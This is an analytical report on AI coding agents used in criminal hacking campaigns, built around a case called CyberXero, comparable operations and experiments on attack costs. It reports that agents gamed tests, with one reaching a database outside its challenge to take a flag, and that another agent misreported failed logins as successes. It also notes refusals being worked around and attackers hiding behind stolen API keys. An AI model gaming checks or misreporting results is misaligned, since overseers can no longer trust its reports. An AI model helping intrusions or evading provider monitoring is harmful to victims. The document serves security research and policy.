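The difference between a tester and an attacker is clearer over a whole campaign than in any single request. A tester normally works on one client's systems and usually needs only a small sample of data to prove a flaw exists, not half a million subscriber records. Hardly anyone has permission from the owners of 4,708 unrelated sites, though a hosting company checking its customers' sites might come close. A safeguard that looks across many sessions can use these signs, but the model can only base a refusal on what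 it has seen so far. By the time the pattern is clear, the attacker may already have the data.

### What Anthropic could have seen

It looks bad for Anthropic that an outside firm found CyberXero, and only because the attacker left a folder open. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, but it sends the result of each step to a model that normally runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company. The logs that SOCRadar read therefore probably overlapped heavily with text that had already passed through a provider's systems, and the provider had a chance to notice the intrusions months before anyone outside did.

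Anthropic would have had to recognise the activity among an enormous amount of legitimate work, much of which also involves scanning servers and fixing websites. It would also have seen less than SOCRadar in some respects. If Claude wrote a script and CyberXero ran it separately, Claude would have received the request but perhaps none of the results. Anthropic would not have seen the use of Cobalt Strike, work done by hand or stolen files that no model opened. Nor would it have seen PentAGI's work if that used another company's model.

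Attackers can also hide by using someone else's account. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such activity initially seems to the provider to come from the legitimate customer, and banning that customer would punish the victim. The victim also pays for the tokens, so an agent that looks expensive to run against thousands of targets may cost the attacker almost nothing. It is not known whether CyberXero paid for its own use of Claude.

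Anthropic's September report includes a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic that the company first identified after an outside tip. The tip came from investigators at INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner, a project that follows the Russian mercenary group. It helped Anthropic begin its own review, after which the company removed the account and built automated detection for similar operations. Evidence from an attacker's server can complement a provider's records in the same way. SOCRadar could see the stolen data and the other machines, while Anthropic could look for other accounts that behaved like CyberXero's, if SOCRadar or someone else gave it enough to search for.

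The missed detection is thus a fair criticism, but how serious a failure it was is hard to say. A provider would miss some operations and have impressive cases to publish whether it caught 5% of them or 95%. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing how many operations it learned of from others, and how long each had been running when it stepped in.

### What stricter refusals would cost

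Anthropic could make its models refuse more requests, but that can also block security researchers. In April 2026, Claude Code began blocking exploit development and vulnerability analysis that it had handled days earlier, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. One researcher, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. Researchers develop exploits partly to prove that a flaw is real and to test whether a fix works, so a blocked session can delay a repair.

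Stricter refusals also tend to hinder honest users more than criminals. A company researcher may be limited to approved AI tools and will lose time if the approved one refuses. A criminal can rephrase the request, use a stolen key or switch to another tool, and CyberXero already had PentAGI running. Stricter refusals could still deter beginners and slow everyone else down, which matters to a broker whose income depends on the number of attempts. But CyberXero's bulk campaign used known flaws, and much of the help it needed may have been ordinary programming that no provider could refuse without making the product useless to developers.

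Giving approved organisations a less restricted model avoids part of this problem. But applying takes time and requires credentials, which is easier for established security companies than for independent researchers or volunteers who maintain charity websites. The arrangement also gives criminals a reason to target approved users. Anthropic has seen groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

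Another option is for the provider to do the security work itself. As part of its Cyber Mission, Anthropic offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Projects consent by opting in, and Anthropic doesn't have to give strangers access to a powerful model. WordPress and many of its plugins are open source, so the scans could help fix some flaws before criminals find them. They would not have protected the sites CyberXero targeted, whose owners had not installed existing fixes.

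Closer monitoring of accounts looks more promising than broader refusals in a case like this, since the scale of the campaign was its most suspicious feature, but it intrudes more on users' privacy. *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* (Wright, 2026) reported that in mid-2026 users complained on Reddit that Claude Code appeared to covertly flag people in China, or with ties to Chinese AI labs, by signs such as their time zone. One user called it spyware and feared that Anthropic could later put it to worse uses. Developers give Claude Code access to their files and let it run commands, so Anthropic has a strong reason to tell them what it monitors, even though doing so would also help careful criminals avoid notice.

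## Other intrusions, with and without AI agents

Nobody can rerun CyberXero's campaign without Claude Code, so the nearest substitute is to compare it with similar operations from the same year. Some of these used AI agents and others apparently did not. The comparison is rough because the operations also differed in their targets, the flaws they exploited and the number of people behind them.

### A larger WordPress campaign, apparently without agents

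In July 2026, three months before its findings on CyberXero, SOCRadar described a much bigger bulk campaign, aimed mostly at WordPress sites. It gave the name WP-SHELLSTORM to a criminal group, probably Chinese-speaking, that planted web shells on hacked sites to sell access to them. SOCRadar's *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026) relied on the same kind of evidence as the later report, a folder the group had left open to the internet for 22 days. The folder held target lists with more than 1.4 million domains and tools for exploiting 27 known flaws.

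The group never got into most of those sites. According to The Hacker News (2026), Ctrl-Alt-Intel, which had found the same folder, counted 25,195 separate sites with evidence of a break-in, while SOCRadar counted a little over 5,700 active web shells. These figures can both be right, since a web shell stops working once the owner finds it. The 25,195 sites are almost 60 times the 429 panels in CyberXero's analysed run, but that was one run, and WP-SHELLSTORM made at least eighteen.

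SOCRadar's report on WP-SHELLSTORM doesn't mention AI. The Hacker News calls the operation ordinary and attributes its success to public exploits, automated scanning and a very long list of targets. The only trace of AI is in Peter Bassill's *Three weeks with the door open*, which says an AI assistant had plainly written some of the comments in the group's scripts. If so, a model helped with the programming, perhaps with the scanner that the group took through eight versions. None of these accounts describes an agent choosing targets or working inside a hacked site. WP-SHELLSTORM is therefore a good example of what scripts can do without agents, though it may not have been entirely free of AI.

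The group's success rate depended mostly on which flaw it exploited. By its own count, it planted web shells on 17,064 of the 45,057 sites it attacked through a plugin called Breeze, or 38%. Through another plugin, ThemeREX Addons, it succeeded on 3,378 of 46,648 sites, or 7%. A flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a rival to WordPress, worked on only 77 of more than 560,000 sites. The Breeze figure is surprisingly high for a flaw that only affects sites with an unusual setting switched on, so the group may have chosen its targets well or counted its successes generously.

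CyberXero's 9.1% success rate is far above the Bissa operator's, which was under one in a thousand, but it isn't exceptional compared with WP-SHELLSTORM's rates. Those rates count web shells, which CyberXero planted on only 0.7% of its targets. An AI agent isn't needed to explain either the scale of CyberXero's bulk campaign or its success rate.

Claude Code may still have saved CyberXero a lot of work. It is unclear how many people ran WP-SHELLSTORM or how many hours they put in, and a team of five working full time could match one person with an agent. But the attempts themselves probably already took too little work for an agent to save much. Wordfence's *Mass Exploit Campaign Targeting Arbitrary Plugin Installation Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that its firewall blocked more than 8,755,000 attempts against two plugins with about 48,000 active installations between them. That is roughly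 180 blocked attempts per installation, so attackers must have hit the same sites repeatedly or tried sites that didn't have the plugins. They would only waste attempts on that scale if each one took almost no effort.

### AI as a toolmaker

A second SOCRadar report from July, *WP Botnet Master* (2026), shows AI helping at an earlier point. It describes a network of more than 15 rented servers that guessed WordPress passwords. The network had collected over 2.1 million administrator credentials from 606,591 domains, and SOCRadar also found 137 active web shells. The firm traced the server to a student on a paid course that teaches people to attack WordPress with commercial AI assistants. The toolchain included Claude and Google's Gemini.

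SOCRadar believes that the student acted alone and that the course lets people with almost no skill do the same. If so, AI has made it much easier to get started. But once the software existed, it ran as ordinary automation and did not need a model for each new site.

It is hard to say how much of this the AI contributed. The student bought a web shell on an underground market and took an exploit from a public code repository, and the many leftover repair and test scripts suggest a lot of manual work. SOCRadar quotes another paying student who claimed to have done nothing but drink soda while the system worked. But people who have paid for a course tend to want to believe it was worth the money, and the seller has an incentive to repeat their praise.

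AI can also help attackers who don't use it themselves. *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that AI had helped both to find a flaw in WordPress and to turn it into a working attack. Anyone with a script could then use that attack. AI could therefore have contributed to any rise in hacked WordPress sites that summer, even if none of the criminals ran a coding agent. A criminal who did run one could have succeeded mainly because of the new flaw.

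### One operator with several agents

Both problems affect the case that most resembles CyberXero's. Panwar, writing for CloudSEK, analysed the exposed working folder of a Chinese-speaking operator who used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two open-source agents. The operator sent them tasks through the messaging app Telegram and let them run without approving each step. Between 10 and 28 July 2026, the operation compromised 8,996 WordPress sites and created a new administrator account on each. Just over half of the sites were hosted in the United States, Germany and France, which is roughly where one would expect WordPress servers to be.

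That is 21 times CyberXero's 429 panels, but only about a third of WP-SHELLSTORM's total over a similar period. The operator was also exploiting the newly public WordPress flaws that Constantin described, before many owners had installed the fix. An automated pipeline compromised the sites, so the agents may have built and supervised it without handling each site individually. The DFIR Report found a similar arrangement in the Bissa case. An automated pipeline exploited the targets and scored the results, while Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, helped coordinate the work.

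The variety of the work is better evidence of the agents' effect than the number of sites is. In under three weeks, apparently alone, the operator ran the WordPress campaign, attacked cryptocurrency companies, installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines, and developed a new system for controlling hacked computers. Panwar's review of the cryptocurrency campaign found about 34 breaches backed by real stolen secrets or data. Without agents, a criminal would probably have needed help or had to drop some of these projects.

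Panwar also checked the operator's claims against the files. Most of the cryptocurrency keys in the folder came from an unrelated fraud gang's unprotected database, so the operator didn't need to break in to get them. A sweep of 6,326 targets for a different flaw produced no confirmed compromise. Using agents did not make up for choosing a poor flaw to exploit, and neither had using scripts in the WP-SHELLSTORM case.

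At least one intrusion involved GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as well as Claude. A second server passed requests to GLM during the intrusion.

### Agents against chosen organisations

Agents should help more when targets differ. The best recent example is in VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* (October 2026). A single operator ran AI agents from one server in 66 separate operations against named organisations. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Taiwan's legislature, and companies in payments, travel and retail. VULONE thinks the motive was money and found no evidence of state sponsorship.

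The agents gained some level of access in 48 of the 66 operations. They gained full control of a system in six, could run commands with lesser rights in 39, and got as far as a web shell in three. The introduction puts all this within sixteen days, but VULONE's own project dates span three weeks, from 24 September to 14 October.

A success rate of 73% is remarkable against organisations of this kind. It may somewhat overstate the operator's success, since VULONE counted active projects and the operator could have dropped hopeless targets before then. Access to one system can also mean access to a forgotten server on the edge of a network. Even with generous allowance for both, scripts alone are a much weaker explanation for one person breaking into dozens of organisations in three weeks than for break-ins at thousands of WordPress sites with the same flaw.

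The agents were nominally expensive to run. VULONE estimates that they used 36.7 billion tokens, an average of more than half a billion per operation. The operator spread the expense over six subscription accounts and 16 identities on CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. VULONE interprets this as a way of avoiding costs.

People kept much more control in another operation, which SOCRadar linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a Russian-speaking operator wrote a separate prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while an agent called OpenCode carried out the work. OpenCode used commercial models through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. The logs contain 8,257 messages in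 133 sessions, and the attackers targeted an estimated 62 organisations. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers and 46 builds of the programs that encrypt victims' files.

Having to approve every step limits how many victims one person can handle, so the agent probably saved the attackers more typing and research than attention. SOCRadar named reused passwords, not AI, as the main reason for the attackers' reach. In one case, a single password opened the victim's servers, backups and security software, a weakness any competent intruder could have exploited.

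At the other extreme, Google's threat-intelligence team described a criminal group whose agents worked largely on their own. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group used several agents together in a large campaign to steal credentials. Criminals can also steal credentials quickly without agents. Over two days in May, the WP-SHELLSTORM group took 613 configuration files from nine companies, and many of the files contained passwords and cloud keys. Knowing how many different systems the credentials came from would help show what the agents added in the case Google described, because a script can collect credentials from many identical systems in an afternoon.

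| Operation | AI's part | People's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP-SHELLSTORM | Perhaps some help with programming | Ran scripts against long target lists | 25,195 sites with evidence of a break-in |
| WP Botnet Master | Claude and Gemini in the toolchain | One student ran the network | Credentials from 606,591 domains, 137 active web shells |
| Operator described by Panwar | Claude Code, Codex and other agents | Set tasks by phone | 8,996 WordPress sites in 19 days |
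| Operator described by VULONE | Agents run from one server | One operator | Some access in 48 of 66 operations |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | OpenCode with commercial models | Wrote prompts and reviewed every step | An estimated 62 organisations targeted |
| Group described by Google | Several agents working together | Little, since Google calls the system autonomous | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |

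Espionage groups have also used AI agents. Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, reports on Vapor Panda, a group that the security firm CrowdStrike connects to China. It used ARTEX, an open-source framework for running AI agents against computer systems. CrowdStrike found that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within about two weeks but placed its backdoor at only about nine. An agent can reduce the effort of trying 200 organisations without making most of them easier to enter.

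In its account of a Chinese-speaking criminal group, Cisco Talos concludes that AI lets attackers scale up complex intrusions with less expertise. This is plausible, but it is an expert judgement based on one group that had AI. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, told The Hacker News that it was safe to assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If that is nearly true, researchers will soon have no recent intrusions without AI to compare with those that used it.

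### Counts of frameworks and incidents

Broader counts don't rely on a handful of cases, but none measures successful crime. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, checks daily for exposed copies of 15 AI attack frameworks. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 copies on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 a day earlier. Most of the increase came from one framework, PentestCode, whose count tripled overnight, so daily changes are weak evidence of the trend.

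The scans find installed software that anyone on the internet can reach. Shadowserver stresses that some of it belongs to security teams testing their own systems. Over two weeks, its decoy servers received traffic from more than 80 addresses running such frameworks. The decoys cover only a small part of the internet, and an attacker can send traffic from a different address, so the other copies aren't necessarily harmless. The scans don't detect Claude Code, because it isn't among the 15 frameworks they look for. They might have found CyberXero's copy of PentAGI if its control page was reachable from the internet.

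Wiz, a cloud-security company, counts incidents instead. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes explosive growth in successful attacks by AI agents. Wiz had previously identified a trend from nine incidents, and in the three weeks before 23 November, security companies disclosed twenty that it connects to the same trend. Requests for help to Wiz's incident-response team also tripled.

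These figures fit a large, real surge, but they also depend on what companies choose to disclose and how hard they look. Once Wiz and others had published the typical signs of an agent at work, more investigators would have recognised them, including in attacks they might earlier have attributed to scripts. Requests for help can triple because more companies suffer break-ins, because frightened companies call sooner, or because rival firms have no staff free. Wiz describes Google's threat-intelligence team as an internal partner, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

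### The removal of ARTEX

On 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked ARTEX to intrusions by state-aligned groups, its developer removed the code from GitHub, the main website for sharing software. This was a rough test of whether removing a tool slows its spread. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the agents, between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal.

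The removal did not stop people from getting ARTEX. Someone posted an English translation on GitHub the same day, and by late November users had made more than 6,900 copies of it there. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

It is less clear that the removal caused the growth. Of the consoles counted, 831 appeared before 8 October. If June and July were as quiet as August, most of these must have appeared in September and the first days of October, at well over 100 a week. ARTEX was already spreading quickly when its developer withdrew it, and the publicity about its use by spies may have attracted more new users than the removal did.

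There were also fewer attackers than consoles. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. Many consoles also belonged to security researchers and testers. Half of all the consoles were online for 8 days or less, which would fit people who were curious about a tool in the news.

The count also doesn't show that attackers switched tools. New consoles may belong to newcomers or to people who run several frameworks at once, so researchers would have to follow the same people from one program to another. McCarthy and Ramati stress that attacks with ARTEX come from many unrelated operators. The episode is also a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic shut criminals out of Claude Code, because Anthropic can cut off a banned account's access to Claude, while anyone with a copy of ARTEX can keep running it with whatever model they can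 get.

### Careless criminals and interested vendors

Most of the detailed cases, including CyberXero's, are known because someone left a folder exposed online. They are therefore a sample of careless operators, and careful ones may use agents more or less often, and with more or less skill. The sample probably also overrepresents AI use. McCarthy and Ramati note that ARTEX's console was open to the internet by default and that many users never secured it, which makes ARTEX use easier to discover. Coding agents also keep detailed logs, while a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a script may leave almost no evidence of it.

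Agents are often easy to spot from the victim's side too. Wiz found them labelling their own activity as penetration testing and trying every way in at once. Investigators will recognise an agent that behaves like this, but they may mistake a less conspicuous one for a person.

Researchers then decide which finds to publish. Failed operations are probably scarce in the public record, because an agent that runs for a month and uses a billion tokens without breaking into anything is less interesting to report. Most of the companies that publish these reports also sell security products. SOCRadar's WP-SHELLSTORM report recommends the firm's own product for finding forgotten servers, and Wiz's article points customers to its detection tools. Words like "explosive" therefore deserve less weight than the counts behind them. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, though, and SOCRadar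 published WP-SHELLSTORM without mentioning AI at a time when doing so would have attracted more attention.

Sensors can detect attackers without relying on forgotten folders. The security company GreyNoise runs decoy systems across the internet and watches what attackers do to them. GreyNoise's *Open Season on Kapibala* describes an attacker, apparently a Chinese speaker, who stole more than 18,000 sensitive records from a Western government by exploiting WordPress. GreyNoise noticed the attacker because the same internet address kept appearing in scans and attacks, so this method has its own bias, towards attackers who reuse addresses. It also reveals less about the role of AI than an attacker's own logs do. The theft illustrates that one well-chosen WordPress site can be worth more to a criminal than thousands of panels, with or without an AI agent.

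### Access prices

Market prices for access could avoid some of these problems, because careful criminals sell access too. If agents have made break-ins much cheaper, brokers should be able to offer more access, and competition should push prices down. The reports on these operations contain little useful price data. SOCRadar calls WP-SHELLSTORM an access brokerage, but its public report gives no price for a web shell. Its report on WP Botnet Master includes a price of $35 for a rival hacking toolkit. That shows such software is cheap, but it doesn't show what a buyer would pay for access to a particular company.

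Even a good set of prices from 2025 and 2026 would need careful interpretation. Sellers on criminal forums often accept a different price from the one they advertise. The average could fall simply because brokers were selling access to more small websites and fewer large companies, and it could hold steady despite cheaper break-ins if ransomware groups were buying more. Brokers might also use agents to exploit victims themselves and keep the best access off the market. The most useful figure would be the price over time of one narrow kind of access, such as administrator rights on a small online shop, along with the number of offers. A falling price and a growing number of offers would suggest that access had become cheaper to supply, though new WordPress flaws could have the same effect as new agents.

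## Experiments on what AI agents do to the cost of intrusion

Researchers can set the same break-in task with and without an AI agent and record the cost of each attempt. Applying their results to CyberXero requires defining "cheaper" precisely, because an agent can lower one cost of an intrusion while raising another.

### What "cheaper" means

Attackers spend money on servers, tokens and tools, and time on typing commands and supervising agents. They also risk being arrested or losing accounts and servers that took effort to set up. An agent that tries every way in at once might save its operator an afternoon but set off alarms that a patient intruder would have avoided.

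Unlike time, skill isn't used up when an attacker uses it. People without it have to learn it, hire somebody who has it or give up. A tool that replaces skill therefore adds new attackers, whereas a tool that saves time lets existing attackers do more.

Each cost has a fixed part, which the attacker pays once, and a marginal part, which each further target adds. Writing a script and learning how a flaw works are fixed costs. The tokens an agent spends on one website are a marginal cost, and so are the minutes its operator spends checking the result. If F is the set-up cost, c the cost per target, N the number of targets and p the share of targets that the attacker gets into, the average cost of one access is:

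(F + cN) / (pN)

Here F + cN is the attacker's total spending, and pN is the number of successful break-ins. F and c include working time, valued at what an hour is worth to the attacker. They could also include risk, as an expected loss, but there are no good figures for it.

### An example with invented prices

The automated run that SOCRadar analysed covered 4,708 targets (N) and yielded 429 administration panels (pN). Suppose, using invented prices, that set-up cost $2,000, including the operator's time, and that each target added five cents. The run would then have cost $2,235.40, or $5.21 per administration panel.

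| Invented assumption | Cost per panel |
|---|---|
| Set-up $2,000, five cents per target | $5.21 |
| Half the set-up cost | $2.88 |
| Half the cost per target | $4.94 |
| Twice as many panels from the same targets | $2.61 |
| An agent visits every site, at $2 per target | $26.61 |

Under these assumptions, set-up makes up nearly nine-tenths of the spending, so a tool that wrote the attack script and configured the servers would save far more than one that made each attempt cheaper. At 40,000 targets, however, the attempts would cost as much in total as set-up, and beyond that the cost per target would matter more.

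Sending an agent to every site makes sense only if it gets into many more of them. At $2 per site, it would have to succeed on 46.5% of the sites, instead of 9.1%, to bring the cost per panel back to $5.21. It would be much cheaper to attack with a script and then have an agent look only at the 429 panels, which at $2 each would raise the cost per panel to $7.21.

With only a handful of chosen victims, reducing the work per company saves more than reducing the set-up cost. If set-up again costs $2,000 and each of ten companies takes $1,000 of work, the total is $12,000. Halving the set-up cost saves $1,000, while halving the work per company saves $5,000. CyberXero's manual campaign was closer to this case.

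The public record gives N and p for one run, but not F or c. It does not show what CyberXero paid for servers and tokens, how many hours the operator worked, or how many other runs shared the same set-up. Measuring the saving would also require F, c and p for the same operator working without Claude Code. Controlled studies can at least suggest how large the difference might be.

### Dollars per success

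Some researchers report cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This is the formula above without F, or c divided by p.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* applies this measure to ten practice websites. Each site had a flaw modelled on a real incident, and nobody was defending it. An agent succeeded if it retrieved a hidden piece of text called a flag, as in capture-the-flag hacking contests. The agents ran on three models from 2025 and solved nine of the ten challenges. Six of those cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

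When the agents had to search a wider domain and choose their own targets, they missed some of the flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. A broker's search for vulnerable sites is closer to this wider search. The prices also exclude building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to supervise it. Wiz Research and Irregular warn that the cost of mass scanning needs to be calculated differently.

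Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap* (2026) compared the agents' cost of under $50 with close to $100,000 for people doing the same work. The larger figure probably comes from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, since the bounties listed for the original incidents add up to $92,300. But a bounty mostly reflects what a flaw was worth to the company, which can be far more than the finder's labour cost. In a real investigation from the same study, an agent worked for an hour and took about 500 actions without finding how an intruder had got in. A person who had watched it fail then found the opening in about five minutes.

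Longer attacks cost more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network on which a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version completed it in six of ten. Claude Opus 4.6, which did not have Mythos's restrictions on access, averaged 16 steps.

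AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Twenty hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour would cost $1,200, but the Opus 4.6 runs completed only half the attack on average. The cost per successful attack can't be calculated for a model that never completes one.

Prices are also falling quickly. AISI compared Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, a model released four months later that anyone can download and run. On shorter tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. A criminal who runs a downloaded model also has no provider account that can be shut down.

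### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison with paid experts. The researchers let ten professionals and several AI agents search for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They scored up to ten hours of work and gave more points for severe or technically difficult flaws. One version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were valid.

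The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The paper's abstract compares the professional's rate with $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS, but the $18 version came seventh, with six valid flaws. Over the ten scored hours, the $18 version cost about $30 per valid flaw and the $59 version about $66. The ten professionals averaged 6.9 valid flaws each, or $87 per flaw at $60 an hour.

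The agents were cheaper per flaw, but by much less than the difference in hourly rates suggests. These figures also exclude the cost of the researchers who watched the agents the whole time. Paying one of them $60 an hour would have made both versions more expensive than the professionals. Criminals have less reason to watch so closely, because they care little if an agent damages someone else's network.

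ARTEMIS was particularly good at following up many leads at once, with up to eight copies of the model working in parallel. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS reported some failed logins as successes.

The network had its usual protections, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. A real intruder might not have got as far. Claude Code, running a 2025 model, refused the task and found nothing.

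### Novices with and without AI

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, and a test of an agent working alone doesn't measure it. AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a randomised trial of uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were novices or people with some technical background. Half had access to AI models as chatbots, and the other half had no access.

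The chatbots made little measurable difference. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that AI helps novices more.

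The novices gained most on the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding, meaning that AI gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started. In crime, onboarding would mostly reduce the fixed cost of becoming an attacker.

Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, using two Claude models publicly available in April 2026 and instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

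This is a large change from people struggling for up to eight hours with a chatbot. However, the models were newer and an agent now did the work itself instead of advising a person, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. The researchers also operated Claude Code themselves, so the result measures an agent with a little help rather than a second group of novices. In at least one case, a model benefited from progress that another had already made on the same target. Even so, if the instructions required no expertise, a novice who could install Claude Code should have got similar results.

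### What skilled people gain

The evidence on experts is less controlled. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Agents were not assigned at random, and strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them, so the contest can't show how much of the gap the agents caused.

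That problem also appears in another Hack The Box contest, where 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the teams that most needed help mostly didn't use them. Hack The Box also sells training in human skills, so it benefits from the conclusion that those skills still matter.

Experts can also use AI to find new flaws cheaply. Kues describes using $25 of AI to find one of the WordPress flaws that CyberXero exploited (*Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, 2026). The $25 doesn't include Kues's own time or expertise.

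Knowing how to work with AI may be a separate skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person contest in which people with little contest experience but a lot of AI expertise reached competitive scores, while people with more contest experience who were new to AI solved few of the challenges.

| Study | Who did the work | Comparison | Defences | Result |
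|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz Research and Irregular | Agents alone | A tester who solved the tasks first | None | 9 of 10 tasks solved, at no more than $10 per success |
| AISI | Agents alone | An estimated 20 hours for an expert | None | Full attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Lin and colleagues | Agents alone | Ten professionals | Real, but relaxed for the test | Best agent came second |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical people with chatbots | Similar people without AI | None | Mostly no significant uplift |
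| Sperisen and colleagues | Claude Code with minimal help | Results of the earlier trial | None | Every task solved, for under $20 in total |
| Mitchell | Teams with agents, including experts | Human-only teams | None | Up to 4.1 times the output among elite teams |

### When somebody defends the network

Defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacking agents on simulated networks and reports success rates of 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% when other AI agents defended the networks. If a defender halves the success rate, p, the cost of each access doubles, even if the attacker's spending stays the same. A human security team might do better or worse than these AI defenders.

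Defenders also raise an attacker's risk of getting caught. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test on simulated networks, found that agents left warning signals when under pressure from defences, and that their results varied widely from run to run. An attacker can easily repeat a failed run in a laboratory, where alarms have no consequences, but each repeat against a real company gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

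The lack of defenders in these tests matters less for CyberXero's bulk campaign than for the manual one. Often nobody is watching a small WordPress site, so an undefended test may be fairly realistic. An energy company in a country at war probably has people looking for intruders, so results from undefended networks are a poor guide to what an agent could do there.

### Why criminals may gain less or more than tests suggest

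Test targets are usually cleaner than the ones criminals attack. The designers know that a flaw exists, and the agent can confirm success by finding a flag. Outside a test, an agent may waste hours on a secure system or mistake a trivial finding for a breakthrough. Agents can also exploit the test itself. One in the Wiz and Irregular study used a configuration error to reach a database outside its challenge and took the flag from there. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A score that includes such shortcuts can overstate how well an agent would do against a real target.

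Models may refuse less often in tests than they do when criminals use them. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. CyberXero also got around refusals, but this took time. Refusals add to F if they come up once while the operator prepares a script, but they add to c if the agent refuses again at each victim, which hinders a large campaign much more.

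However, many of the published results come from models that were already out of date by late 2026. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. Low token limits can also hide what models can do. In joint work with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Runs at the higher limit cost only about $10 on average, which a criminal pursuing one valuable victim could easily afford.

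Criminals can also improve an agent by building better software around the model, a fixed cost that can raise p on every later target. *The Offensive Frontier* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models and only one could carry out a complete attack. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* explains that such software additions undercut the ranking of the models. CyberXero's 51 specialised agents may have been an attempt at the same kind of improvement, although it is unknown whether they worked better than one agent with good instructions.

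### New attackers or faster ones

The RAND follow-up is the best evidence for the view that agents let unskilled people do skilled work. Without an expert directing it, Claude Code solved problems that nearly everyone in the trial had failed to solve. The student who ran the password-guessing network that SOCRadar described in July also fits this view.

The other view is that agents mainly save skilled people time. The Hack The Box results suggest this, as do reports from companies using the strongest models for defence. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes users who found that these models may still need significant human expertise. A skilled person can choose a promising target, notice when an agent is stuck and throw out false results.

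Both views can be right because they apply to different work. A novice with an agent can now solve a good number of prepared challenges, which remove many of the decisions that require experience. A whole criminal operation still requires someone to choose victims, judge what the access is worth and find buyers, and the experiments hardly test these tasks.

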